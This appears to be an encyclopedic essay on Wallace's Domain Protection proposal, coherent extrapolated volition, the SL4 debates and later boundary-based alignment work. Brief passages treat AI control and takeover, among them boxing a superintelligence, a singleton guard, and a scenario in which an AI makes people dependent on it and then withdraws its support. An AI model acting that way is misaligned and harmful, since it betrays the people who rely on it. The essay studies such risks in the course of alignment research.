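# Russell Wallace's Domain Protection proposal and coherent extrapolated volition

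## Coherent extrapolated volition and the SL4 mailing list, 2004

Domain Protection is a proposal for how a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, should use its power. Russell Wallace put it to the SL4 mailing list in the mid-2000s. The machine would divide the available resources into protected domains, and the residents of each domain would live by their own rules. Wallace was answering coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a plan Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out in a single document in 2004. Under CEV, the machine would work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and then carry it out.

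### The list and its expectations

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, had split the list off from the extropians, an older forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. One member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew. A person's shock level was the level of technology they could face with "calm acceptance", according to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the level of the most shocking ideas. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described the list as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced subjects.

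The list's writers included Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI system, and Bill Hibbard, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky's plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also posted there, and Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, thanked him for an essay on how evolution could lead to dystopia. Some members also gave time or money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small nonprofit that employed Yudkowsky. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, reported that the institute planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, starting from a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own code. The development team had two confirmed members. The largest gift that spring was $7,000, and a fund drive was meant to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

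These people cared about the machine's goal because they expected the machine to arrive fast. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, predicted that once seed AI code had a worldwide network to run on, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described Yudkowsky's view as a "hard takeoff", in which a program rewrites itself from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes. On that view, the first such machine has no rival of its own kind and nobody has time to correct it, so the goal it starts with determines everyone's future.

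Yudkowsky and his correspondents had already argued for years about life under a single machine, which they called the Sysop, after the system operator of a computer network. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied to a worry that such a protector might eventually go wrong and need correcting. Another message, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, argues that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around is as solid a safeguard as a physical law. A sceptic on SL4 objected, in *Re: Sysop yet again*, that the whole idea assumed future people would stay individuals and would value safety above whatever they had to give up for it. There was also disagreement about how fast an AI would become superintelligent. Goertzel thought this was a key difference between Hibbard and the institute, according to Hibbard's *SIAI critique*. Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated it at book length.

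### A decision and a volition

SL4 members called a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity a "Friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky had developed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, posted in June, Yudkowsky (2004) announced a new document about what "good for humanity" should mean, first called Collective Volition. He joked that he would assume the entire species was okay with it if he heard no objections before the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence.

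*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) separates choosing "something nice to do with the AI" from two technical problems: keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, and designing a goal framework that does not accidentally wipe out humanity. CEV addresses only the choice. Yudkowsky thought designing the framework was harder, and compared arguing about the choice to planning a victory party before the battle.

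"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" explains volition with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gave him box A would do as he asked without helping him. Fred has decided to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

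Here the gap is one fact wide. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer and asked what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the man who came out at the end. Working out what that later Fred would want is extrapolation, and Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far anyone should trust it:

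- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree; at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not.

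Yudkowsky thought human helpers, but not the AI, should extrapolate a person's volition only over short distances. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

### From one person to humankind

CEV applies extrapolation to everyone alive. The machine would model what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition matters more morally than the first two. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives public safety as his reason, but examining his mind reveals that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.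 The fourth condition is there because people form their views around other people, who sometimes make them kinder.

The machine then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many extrapolated people without strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. The narrower the future the machine would push people into, the more agreement it would need, but it could rule out a narrow danger with less. For example, if humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody now can follow, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

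Such an asymmetry would give minorities some real protection. But Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days and left the change in the text. He now thought that rules that force compromise could make it too hard for humanity to move on to better ones. He demoted the weighting to a feature of a "Nice Place to Live", which might or might not appear in the machine's starting design.

Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still gives weight to strength of feeling. A small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since few others would gain much from it. Much depends on the exact procedure, however, as a note Yudkowsky added to the article in 2023 shows. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a flaw in one bargaining scheme, whose fallback is a lottery that makes a random person dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely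 want to create a hell for the rest, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. They could then demand all the resources in return for holding off. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery.

Where extrapolated wishes diverge, the machine is supposed to leave options open and wait for people to decide. In an example on Arbital, people agree that they do not want a machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to them. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky expected some agreement because he thought that many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, and that hatreds cancel out (Israelis against Palestinians, Palestinians against Israelis) while the goodwill of a Gandhi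 towards everyone adds up. This is a hopeful guess, which he supported with examples and an analogy from physics.

All of this describes only what he called the initial dynamic, the process that the programmers start. Its main job is to find out what humanity would want in its place, which could be a different machine, a constitution or no machine at all. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition*, explained that the machine would not treat human wants as a target to satisfy, because it could then meet the target by altering people until they were easy to please. Instead, it would treat its choices, including those about its own code, as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide.

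### Why not write in the rules?

A simpler plan would be to give the machine a few good principles. The institute was preparing a website campaign against the best-known example, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. Yudkowsky called all such schemes "Ten Commandments" and thought that their writers would leave most of human value out. His illustration treats what people care about as a sum of separate drives:

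U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Even if the programmers copied the first ten terms into the machine perfectly, it would still act with no regard for the other 235. It might, for instance, restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm. In practice, the programmers would be copying moral sentences, which only make sense to a listener who already has the drives. CEV was to include an "escape hatch" against errors like these. If extrapolated humanity rejected the arrangement, the machine would replace itself or shut down.

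Even a complete list would become outdated. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been glad or horrified that slavery was gone, and most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky assumed that people in 2004 had equally large blind spots, and that rules written then would preserve them.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that if whoever builds the machine gets to write the rules, everyone has a reason to fight over who builds it. He imagined brilliant al-Qaeda programmers, afraid of being wrong, asking what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in their position. "Study the Qur'an" is useless, because the American would never take it. Advice that both sides could give and accept has to leave out their own doctrines, and Yudkowsky thought it would come to something like extrapolating everybody. This argument has more force for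 people who already doubt themselves than for someone who is certain of a principle. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would find something to fight over, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He still kept to the position, and when he restated it in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he named libertarianism and socialism among the ideas that programmers should not build in.

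### What the document left open

The largest gap is how to do the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine takes a reading of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He called his concepts of spread, muddle and distance ad hoc. He did not know whether a machine could predict people well enough without creating conscious copies of them. He also left open whether the plan needed a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

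In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the prediction might never converge and that Yudkowsky had not explained how the machine would recognise a human volition. Yudkowsky had planned for a failure to converge, so the first objection does not show that CEV is dangerous. Hibbard also objected that a machine that shuts itself down would not stop another group from building a worse one, which is harder to answer. Arbital no longer proposes CEV as a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right at the first attempt.

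The 2004 document announces, "as an experiment", that no one may argue on SL4 "about the output of CEV, or what kind of world it will create" without donating to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, $200 bought a year, and $1000 bought a free pass until the Singularity. Past donations counted. The policy exempted technical discussion and anyone who wished to point out a problem, though Yudkowsky promised to bill people who disguised speculation as a problem. That distinction is hard to apply to someone who fears what CEV might do to a minority, because they can only describe the problem by speculating about the output.

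### The person who wants no part of it

The document contains such an exchange. Yudkowsky had conceded that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, and that he saw no safe way to rule this out in advance. Christian Rovner, one of the institute's volunteers, was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted to give power over everyone else to a small minority's idea of an inalienable right. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

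Yudkowsky replied that a collective process can decide to split into individual ones, giving each person his or her own wish, but separate individual processes cannot come together to rewrite the rules between them. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right for all time, including the rule on who counts as an individual. He added that a six-month-old's volition, extrapolated alone, might not include growing up into a human adult. He guessed that humanity would give the successor system a bill of rights, but he would not write one himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

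This is a good reason not to fix an individualist order forever, but it is a weaker answer to Rovner. A collective process can also take irreversible steps, and a minority that loses its vote in the first round may have no second round in which to regain it. Yudkowsky's Last Judge could only stop the project for everyone. The escape hatch likewise applies to humanity as a whole, unlike the escape clause that Wallace would later request for people who refuse the common path. Yudkowsky did say that CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to agree with it. Dissenters could therefore disagree with the outcome, but they would still have to live with it, and those whose wishes the machine had weighed and overridden would have no clear place to go.

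## Wallace's proposal and the SL4 debate, 2005

Domain Protection (DP) would give such people a domain of their own, protected by the machine. Wallace's full statement of the plan is hard to find today, so it is unclear how he meant the machine to size the domains, what it would enforce inside them, and whether residents could leave.

If residents cannot leave their domain, a child born into a harsh one is stuck with rules that her grandparents chose. If they can, the machine has to uphold the right to leave even where a domain's own rules forbid it, so every domain is subject to at least one law it did not make. The machine might need to enforce other laws too, since a right to leave is little use to someone who has never heard of the other domains or who would arrive there with nothing.

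Wallace's views are known mainly from a reply by another list member, Michael Wilson. On 15 November, in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, Wilson (2005) quoted Wallace passage by passage and answered him. The first passage is a remark that some of DP's problems might be solvable and that it could become part of "a workable hybrid strategy". It appears under Wallace's name, but the double quotation marks in the margin show that Wallace was quoting an earlier message, probably one of Wilson's. Wallace replied to it that DP and CEV might be closer than they looked. Wilson thought they were "quite different".

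### Five ways to set a machine's goals

To explain the difference, Wilson sorted designs for a Friendly AI's goals into five approaches:

1. *Fixed rules.* The programmers lay down pronouncements that never change and that shape the rest of human history. Wilson put DP here, together with every attempt to build in an objective morality.
2. *Rules that the machine revises.* The programmers supply ground rules and also "metagoals", which tell the machine how to change its goals as it learns. The goals may or may not settle down quickly. Wilson gave Yudkowsky's earlier *Creating Friendly AI* as an example and, as far as he knew, Goertzel's current design.
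3. *Rules that people revise.* The programmers specify how humans can change the machine's basic goals. In Wilson's example, which he called a failure scenario, the machine obeys any majority vote of the United Nations, including a vote to stop obeying the United Nations. He treated this approach as a special case of rules that the machine revises.
4. *Goals from another source.* The programmers specify as little as they can. The machine works out its goals before it does anything to the world, for instance by scanning every living person's brain and extrapolating what they would want. CEV almost fits, but it keeps a couple of basic rules, such as trying not to create sentient beings during the extrapolation.
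5. *One task and then shutdown.* The machine does something specific and stops. People usually proposed this as an extra limit on fixed rules: the machine would reduce the risks to humanity's survival and then cease all activity.

Wilson called fixed rules "just generally a bad idea", though he did not rule them out completely. He thought humans, especially one working alone, are sharply limited in how well they can think anything through, and he did not want to inflict the results of such thinking on all of future history. This is close to Yudkowsky's case against "Ten Commandments", but Wilson was concerned less with moral blind spots and more with ordinary design error.

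DP may not belong in the same group as an objective morality, because it would set the boundaries between domains and let residents change nearly everything else, whereas a fixed morality would prescribe how everyone should live. Wilson doesn't acknowledge this difference in his post. His objection still applies to whatever the programmers do fix, including some of the hardest questions: how large each share is, who counts as a resident, and what a group may do to its own children.

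Wallace could have tried to meet the objection by letting people amend the protection rules, for example by a vote of nine domains out of ten. DP would then no longer be a set of fixed rules in Wilson's sense, but the tenth domain would be exposed to the other nine, which is the danger the domains were supposed to remove. Any protection has this weakness if a majority can repeal it, and the weakness Wilson described if nobody can. Requiring near-unanimity reduces the danger to small groups but makes mistakes harder to correct.

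### The escape clause

Wallace wanted extrapolation "toned down" from Yudkowsky's version rather than abandoned. He thought a machine needed some intelligent way of interpreting what people want, to avoid what he called "the murder by genie bottle problem". Presumably he meant that a machine that grants exactly what someone asks for could end up killing them. This is a real concession to CEV, because DP alone does not solve the problem. A domain's residents could ask the machine for something disastrous just as easily as humanity could.

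Wallace called the collective part of CEV "the real stumbling block". He wrote that he would have far fewer problems with CEV if it had an escape clause, a right for people to reject the path the others are following and say that their volition is to take a different one. He knew Yudkowsky feared that if people could add preconditions, everyone would want to add their own, but he argued that even if a hundred preconditions are bad, the right number may not be zero.

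Wilson agreed with that last point. He thought Yudkowsky was obsessed with finding a single solution that met a private standard of perfection, though he admitted he might have the wrong impression because he had not focused on this field. He would rather humanity reach the future with a few problems left over than have an unfriendly AI destroy the world while the designers were still refining their design.

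Wilson was less sympathetic to objections to the word "collective". He wrote that SL4's members were devoted individualists who had a knee-jerk reaction to it. He asked them to consider which things in a society should depend on a less-than-unanimous consensus, the least harmful way to reach one, how much of that problem they could hand to smarter minds, and what would happen if they got it wrong. Wilson believed that Yudkowsky had arrived at CEV this way. The exercise shows why some collective decision is hard to avoid. Even DP needs one, because people who disagree about everything else still have to divide the same resources.

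Wilson said the escape clause sounded like DP with everyone starting out in the CEV domain. In theory, programmers did not need to add the clause, since CEV would adopt it by itself if it was a good idea. This follows from Yudkowsky's design, in which the machine should give dissenters a way out if extrapolated humanity would want them to have one.

Wilson thought that CEV's results would depend on its initial conditions and structure much more than Yudkowsky would like. Two teams could build CEV in good faith, make slightly different choices about how to combine people's wishes, and end up with one machine that provides an exit right and one that doesn't. Wilson preferred to adjust the structure and starting assumptions so that the process would reach some conclusions more easily, and he was reluctant to write those conclusions in directly. His approach leaves room for the machine to reject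 a bad idea. But a programmer who tunes the process until it is likely to produce an exit right has still made a choice on everyone's behalf, and outsiders would find that choice harder to spot than a written rule.

The theory has another problem, which Wilson did not raise. The escape clause is meant to protect people from the collective, and under CEV the collective decides whether they get it. A majority that would respect dissenters would probably grant the clause, but dissenters have less to fear from such a majority. They need the clause most when extrapolated humanity would refuse it. For Wallace's purpose, then, it matters a great deal whether the programmers guarantee the clause or leave it to the extrapolation.

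### Three groups under three plans

The differences are easier to see in an invented example, not taken from the SL4 posts, in which humanity consists of three groups. The Farmers, 10 percent of the population, want to live off the land without modern medicine and raise their children the same way. The Uploaders, 30 percent, want to leave their bodies behind, run as software and make copies of themselves. The Mixers, 60 percent, want one open world where anyone can go anywhere and everybody shares the same schools and hospitals.

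Under CEV, the machine extrapolates everyone's wishes. Suppose it finds that the Mixers and Uploaders would, on reflection, strongly want every sick child to get treatment. If the extrapolated Farmers agree, or object only weakly, the villages get medicine whatever the Farmers say today. If they object strongly, the wishes may not cohere, and the machine may leave the matter alone. The programmers have decided how to extrapolate a Farmer and how strong an objection has to be before it counts, though they have not taken a position on medicine.

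Under DP, each group gets a domain, and the Farmers set the rules on medicine in theirs. A child there may die of an infection that a doctor in the next domain could easily cure, and the programmers must decide beforehand whether the machine should step in. They must also decide how often it counts people when sharing out resources. If it recounts every year, the Uploaders can copy themselves until they receive nearly everything. If it counts only once, a group that has many children gets poorer per head. The Mixers can have an open world among themselves, but they object that most of humanity wanted a world without borders, which DP cannot provide however the borders are drawn.

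If CEV includes an escape clause, everyone begins on the common path, but the Farmers can refuse it. The Mixers get more of what they want than under DP, because borders appear only where somebody asks for one. But the programmers have to write the clause, and they must specify whether parents can use it on behalf of their children and how much land and energy the Farmers take with them. Wallace does not settle this in his exchange with Wilson. If people who leave get nothing, few will be able to go, but if they get a full share, the Uploaders may all leave at once to claim theirs.

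| Plan | What the programmers decide | What extrapolation decides | What residents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | How to extrapolate people and measure agreement | Whether medicine reaches the villages, and what replaces the first machine | Whatever the extrapolated wishes leave open |
| DP | Shares, borders, who counts, any right to leave | Little or nothing, except perhaps how to interpret requests | The way of life in each domain |
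| CEV with an escape clause | How to extrapolate people, who may leave and with what | The common path | Whether to stay on the common path, and how to live if they leave |

The clause is ambiguous in a way that matters to the Farmers. Wallace wanted people to have a right to *say* that they refuse, but they would do so by saying that their *volition* lies elsewhere. A Farmer might ask to leave even though the machine has worked out that she would stay if she knew more. Her request may then be the kind of mistake that extrapolation was supposed to catch. But if the machine follows her extrapolated volition instead, it will keep her on the common path against her stated will, and the clause will not have protected her.

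The programmers could hold the machine to Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers. It would explain to the Farmer why it expects her to regret leaving, and let her go if she still wanted to. This seems closest to what Wallace was after, but a superintelligence could probably find an explanation that would persuade almost anyone to stay, so the programmers would need a further rule about how hard it may try to persuade her.

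### Spreading the risk

Domains also have an attraction that has nothing to do with fairness, which is that a mistake in one of them need not ruin the rest. Suppose there are ten equal domains and each independently has a 20 percent chance of going badly. The chance that all ten go badly is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. A single plan for the whole world with the same 20 percent chance of failure would lose everything one time in five.

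But the expected loss is the same in both cases. Each domain holds a tenth of the resources and fails one time in five, so on average 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percent of the total, goes badly. The chance that all ten domains go well is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so DP in this example replaces a 20 percent chance of total disaster with an 89 percent chance that at least one domain fails. Someone who mainly fears total disaster should accept that trade, because the survivors can learn from the failures and rebuild. Someone who cares about the average number of people living in a bad domain gains nothing from it unless those people can leave. If half of them could move somewhere better, the expected share of people left badly off would fall from 20 to 10 percent. This argument for DP therefore also depends heavily on the right to leave.

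The calculation also assumes that the domains fail independently, but they would not, because one machine protects all ten under the same rules and a flaw in those rules could destroy all ten at once. If the chance of such a flaw is 5 percent, the chance of losing everything is about 5 percent, roughly half a million times the earlier figure. The expected loss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 percent.

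DP seems to need a common guard, since something has to stop a strong domain from taking over a weak one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world of self-governing domains under one superintelligence would still be a singleton in this sense, even if the superintelligence rarely interfered.

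Mark Waser had argued on SL4 in May 2004 that, roughly, several guards would be safer than one. In his scenario, a Friendly AI adopts a supposed improvement to its own goals that turns out to be catastrophic, and three other Friendly AIs outvote it. Yudkowsky replied with part of a letter he had written to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It described a culture that always sends two runners with an urgent message, because a runner fails if any part of his body fails. Yudkowsky then imagined runners who could merge into one body with a spare for every part.

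Suppose a runner has two vital parts, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. He finishes the course with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. With two separate runners, the chance that at least one finishes is about 96.4 percent. A merged runner fails only if both copies of the same part fail, so he finishes with probability (1 − 0.1²)², or about 98 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that people overrate the safety of having many minds because humans cannot merge. He added that if a course is too difficult for the merged runner, splitting him up will not help. Two AIs that cared only about paperclips and staples might cooperate by dividing the solar system between them, leaving nothing for humans.

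This weakens the case for several guards, at least if nobody yet knows how to build one good one, but it counts much less against domains. The runners all carry the same message, so pooling their hearts and knees loses nothing, whereas nobody can pool the Farmers' way of life with the Uploaders' and keep what each group values. Separate domains can insure humanity against being wrong about how to live, but not against a badly built guard, the failure that most worried Yudkowsky.

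### Attractors and final states

Other critics of CEV that year had different complaints, and one of them came close to DP without naming it. On 31 August, Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, supposed that minds tend to drift towards one of a few end points, or "attractors", as they grow more intelligent, and that the same person could reach different attractors in different surroundings. He was not comfortable with the machine picking the attractor that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings. The 2004 document asked for more than a simple majority, so his worry fits CEV best if the programmers required little coherence.

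Goertzel then considered dividing the universe into partitions, one for each attractor. Each would get resources in proportion to the chance that a random mind in a random environment would end up there, so attractors with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent would get those shares. This would settle how to size the domains, which Wallace's quoted remarks leave open, although the shares would depend on where people might end up, not on the groups they belong to now. But Goertzel saw that none of the attractors might want the universe divided. The person who ordered the division might be imposing the wishes of his own attractor, with a weight of perhaps 3.2 percent, on all the others. The same objection applies to DP, as the Mixers would point out.

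Goertzel recommended repeating the extrapolation. Humanity would build an extrapolator and study its results together. A second extrapolator would then work from the people who had studied those results, and so on, until successive results largely agreed for a few rounds. He liked this because it kept living people involved in deciding their own fate. Agreement between rounds would not prove that the answer was right, since people who had studied a confident prediction might simply come to accept it. Goertzel offered the idea mostly for amusement, because he thought accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI.

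Hibbard also wanted to keep people involved, through a continuing interaction in which the machine would learn from human happiness and unhappiness. In his December critique he objected that CEV envisions a "final" state of the human future, although nothing in history suggests that progress has an end. The objection is a little unfair to CEV, whose first machine could hand over to a successor that goes on consulting people. It applies more directly to DP as Wilson classified it, because the rules between domains could not change, even though life inside them could.

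Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky ignored politics. He expected the US government to take over any small group that came close to true AI, and cited George Davida, a computer scientist whom the government had threatened with prison in the 1970s over an encryption device he had tried to patent. If Hibbard was right, the people who thought of the protection rules may not get to write them. DP might give rival powers somewhat less to fight about than a winner-takes-all machine would, because each could expect a domain of its own, though they would still have strong reason to fight over the size of the shares.

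## Boundaries between agents as a goal for AI, from 2022

Seventeen years after the SL4 debate, a similar idea appeared in AI alignment research. A machine could respect the boundaries of persons and groups instead of serving their combined preferences. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) began by complaining that utility theory, which describes an agent by the numerical scores it gives to outcomes, leaves out the fact that living things need boundaries and work to maintain them. The boundaries he meant are layers that an outsider could find without being told where they are, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border.

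### A home to walk away to

Utility theory has no natural zero. If a function u describes someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, so the theory doesn't tell us which outcome counts as "no deal". Bargaining theory has to add this from outside, as a "disagreement point": what each side gets if the talks break down. John Nash's well-known solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point,

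(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

where x and y are what the sides get from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without one.

Suppose the Farmers and the Mixers from the earlier example are dividing 100 units of something they both value. If neither side has anything to fall back on, each gets 50. If the Farmers can go home to a life worth 40 units, they get 70. But if the Mixers can threaten to foul the Farmers' wells, so that home would be worth only 10, the Farmers get 55, and the Mixers gain 15 units without carrying out the threat.

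Critch argues that a disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects it from the negotiation, a limitation Nash wrote about in 1953. For many people the protected place is their home, and norms like "mind your own business" help protect it. To find the disagreement point in a given dispute, Critch would first look for a strong physical boundary, then for a convention that protects a weak one. If he found neither, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew their own positions. One of Wallace's domains would be a disagreement point protected by a strong physical boundary, which a superintelligence would enforce.

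Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that the concept was not missing from science, since the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others had written about the boundaries of living systems for years. Critch agreed, but said his claim was about fields built on utility, such as economics and game theory.

### The inside, the boundary and the environment

Critch gave a formal definition in October 2022, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

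- V, the *viscera*, is the inside of the system.
- A, the *active boundary*, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls. It carries the system's actions.
- P, the *passive boundary*, is the part that the outside mainly controls. It carries the system's perceptions.
- E, the *environment*, is everything else.

A living system is then a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its viscera from the environment, with influence going out through A and coming in through P. The boundary and viscera must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside and outside of a system such that anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. "Directed" refers to the separate channels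 for action and perception.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines two measures of leakage:

Infiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Exfiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

Mut is conditional mutual information, or how much an observer learns about one thing from another when the observer already knows whatever stands after the bar. Agg combines the results for all moments, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is therefore how much an observer can learn about the system's next state from the environment's present state, beyond what can be learned from the system's own present state. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction, and the boundary is perfect if both are zero.

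In the simple case of a household, the passive boundary is the doorbell and the letterbox, the active boundary is whatever the family does at the front door, and the viscera include a sleeping baby. Each night the neighbours toss a coin to decide whether to hold a party. If the walls are thick, knowing about the party does not help anyone predict whether the baby will wake, and infiltration is zero. If the walls are thin and the baby wakes on every party night and no others, infiltration is 1 bit per night. If the baby's waking matches the party on only 90 percent of nights, infiltration is about 0.53 bits per night. Exfiltration might happen through the curtains. If the family is out on a random half of its evenings and a burglar on the street can always tell, his plans depend directly on the viscera, and exfiltration is 1 bit per evening.

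The example also shows problems with using these numbers to measure harm. If the neighbours toss their coin on only one night of the year, average infiltration is 1/365, or about 0.003 bits, while the maximum is still 1 bit. A machine that minimised the average might allow a rare but terrible violation, and one that minimised the maximum would not distinguish between waking the baby once and waking it every night. Worse, if the neighbours hold a party every night, nobody is uncertain about it, so infiltration falls to zero even though the baby never sleeps. An attack that was certain to happen would also register as zero. A better measure would probably have to reflect what would happen to the household if the neighbours behaved differently, whether or not they ever do.

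Critch thought that a boundary can be crossed without being violated. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. He describes each by a "decision rule", which gives the probabilities of what the organism does next, given the state of its viscera and boundary. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too. Critch suspected that colonies of very different living things would tend to develop standard protocols for this, because information and causation mean the same to everyone, while most preferences are specific to whoever has them. He labelled this speculation, though he thought it could be turned into a theorem.

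### Dalrymple's safety constraints

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, wanted boundaries to limit what an AI may do. Chris Lakin collected many of Dalrymple's statements in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). In January 2023 Dalrymple wrote that his favourite goal for an advanced AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He considered this much less ambitious than "human values", the sort of target CEV aims at.

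The goal is part of a larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple published in December 2022. Its designers would keep the superintelligence in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks over a limited time. Each plan would have to pass a check against a formal model of the world, including a test that it does not violate the natural boundaries of humans. The architecture depends on Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, there is a set of features, understandable to humans, such that keeping them all close to zero makes it very likely that humanity survives. His main candidates for these features were boundary violations. He commented that Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* described his best hope for the hypothesis well.

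Dalrymple accepted that such a constraint would leave a lot out. The machine probably could not keep people from dying of cancer, since cancer develops inside their boundaries, but it could protect them from violence and pandemics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue that Lakin and Dalrymple published in February 2024, he agreed that designers would have to specify clean air and clean water separately. He also said that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even with the patient's consent. Preventing this would take something like Critch's protocols, and Dalrymple said he did not yet see how to work out their mathematics.

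A commenter on Lakin's compilation raised a harder case, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin suggested that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That helps only if there was a promise, and it relies on an idea of what people are owed that isn't in the definition of a boundary. Dalrymple's time limits might help more, since an AI that is only allowed to carry out short, bounded tasks has less opportunity to make a whole civilisation dependent on it. Enforcement is also a problem. One criticism of *The Elysium Proposal*, a later plan for separate utopias, is that rules written by humans will not hold back a clever AI that wants to hurt someone, and this applies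 to boundary formalisms too.

At the time of the dialogue, a workshop on the concept of boundaries was about to begin, and another on the mathematics was planned for April 2024. Lakin said the British government was funding Dalrymple's wider safety plan with about £50 million over three years. The idea was still in use in July 2025, when Lakin linked to the dialogue in a comment on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The title recalls the "night-watchman state" of libertarian theory, which protects people from force and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

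### Boundaries and domains

All of this looks a lot like Domain Protection, but there seems to be no documented influence. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch discusses related work by Friston, decision theory and a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, but does not mention Wallace. Lakin's compilation doesn't list him either. It is safer to call this a resemblance than an influence, and there are some large differences.

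Wallace wanted to protect a group's share of the resources and its right to live there by its own rules. Dalrymple mainly wanted to protect individual humans, and to some degree animals and perhaps institutions. This difference matters for the Farmers' sick child. Under DP, the Farmers' rules on medicine apply unless the programmers have made an exception. A machine that defends each person's boundary has a reason to treat her, because an infection enters her body from outside, as Dalrymple's pandemics do. But it would have to cross the boundaries of her household and village to do so. Critch's definition applies to cells, families and countries alike, and it does not determine which boundary takes priority when they conflict.

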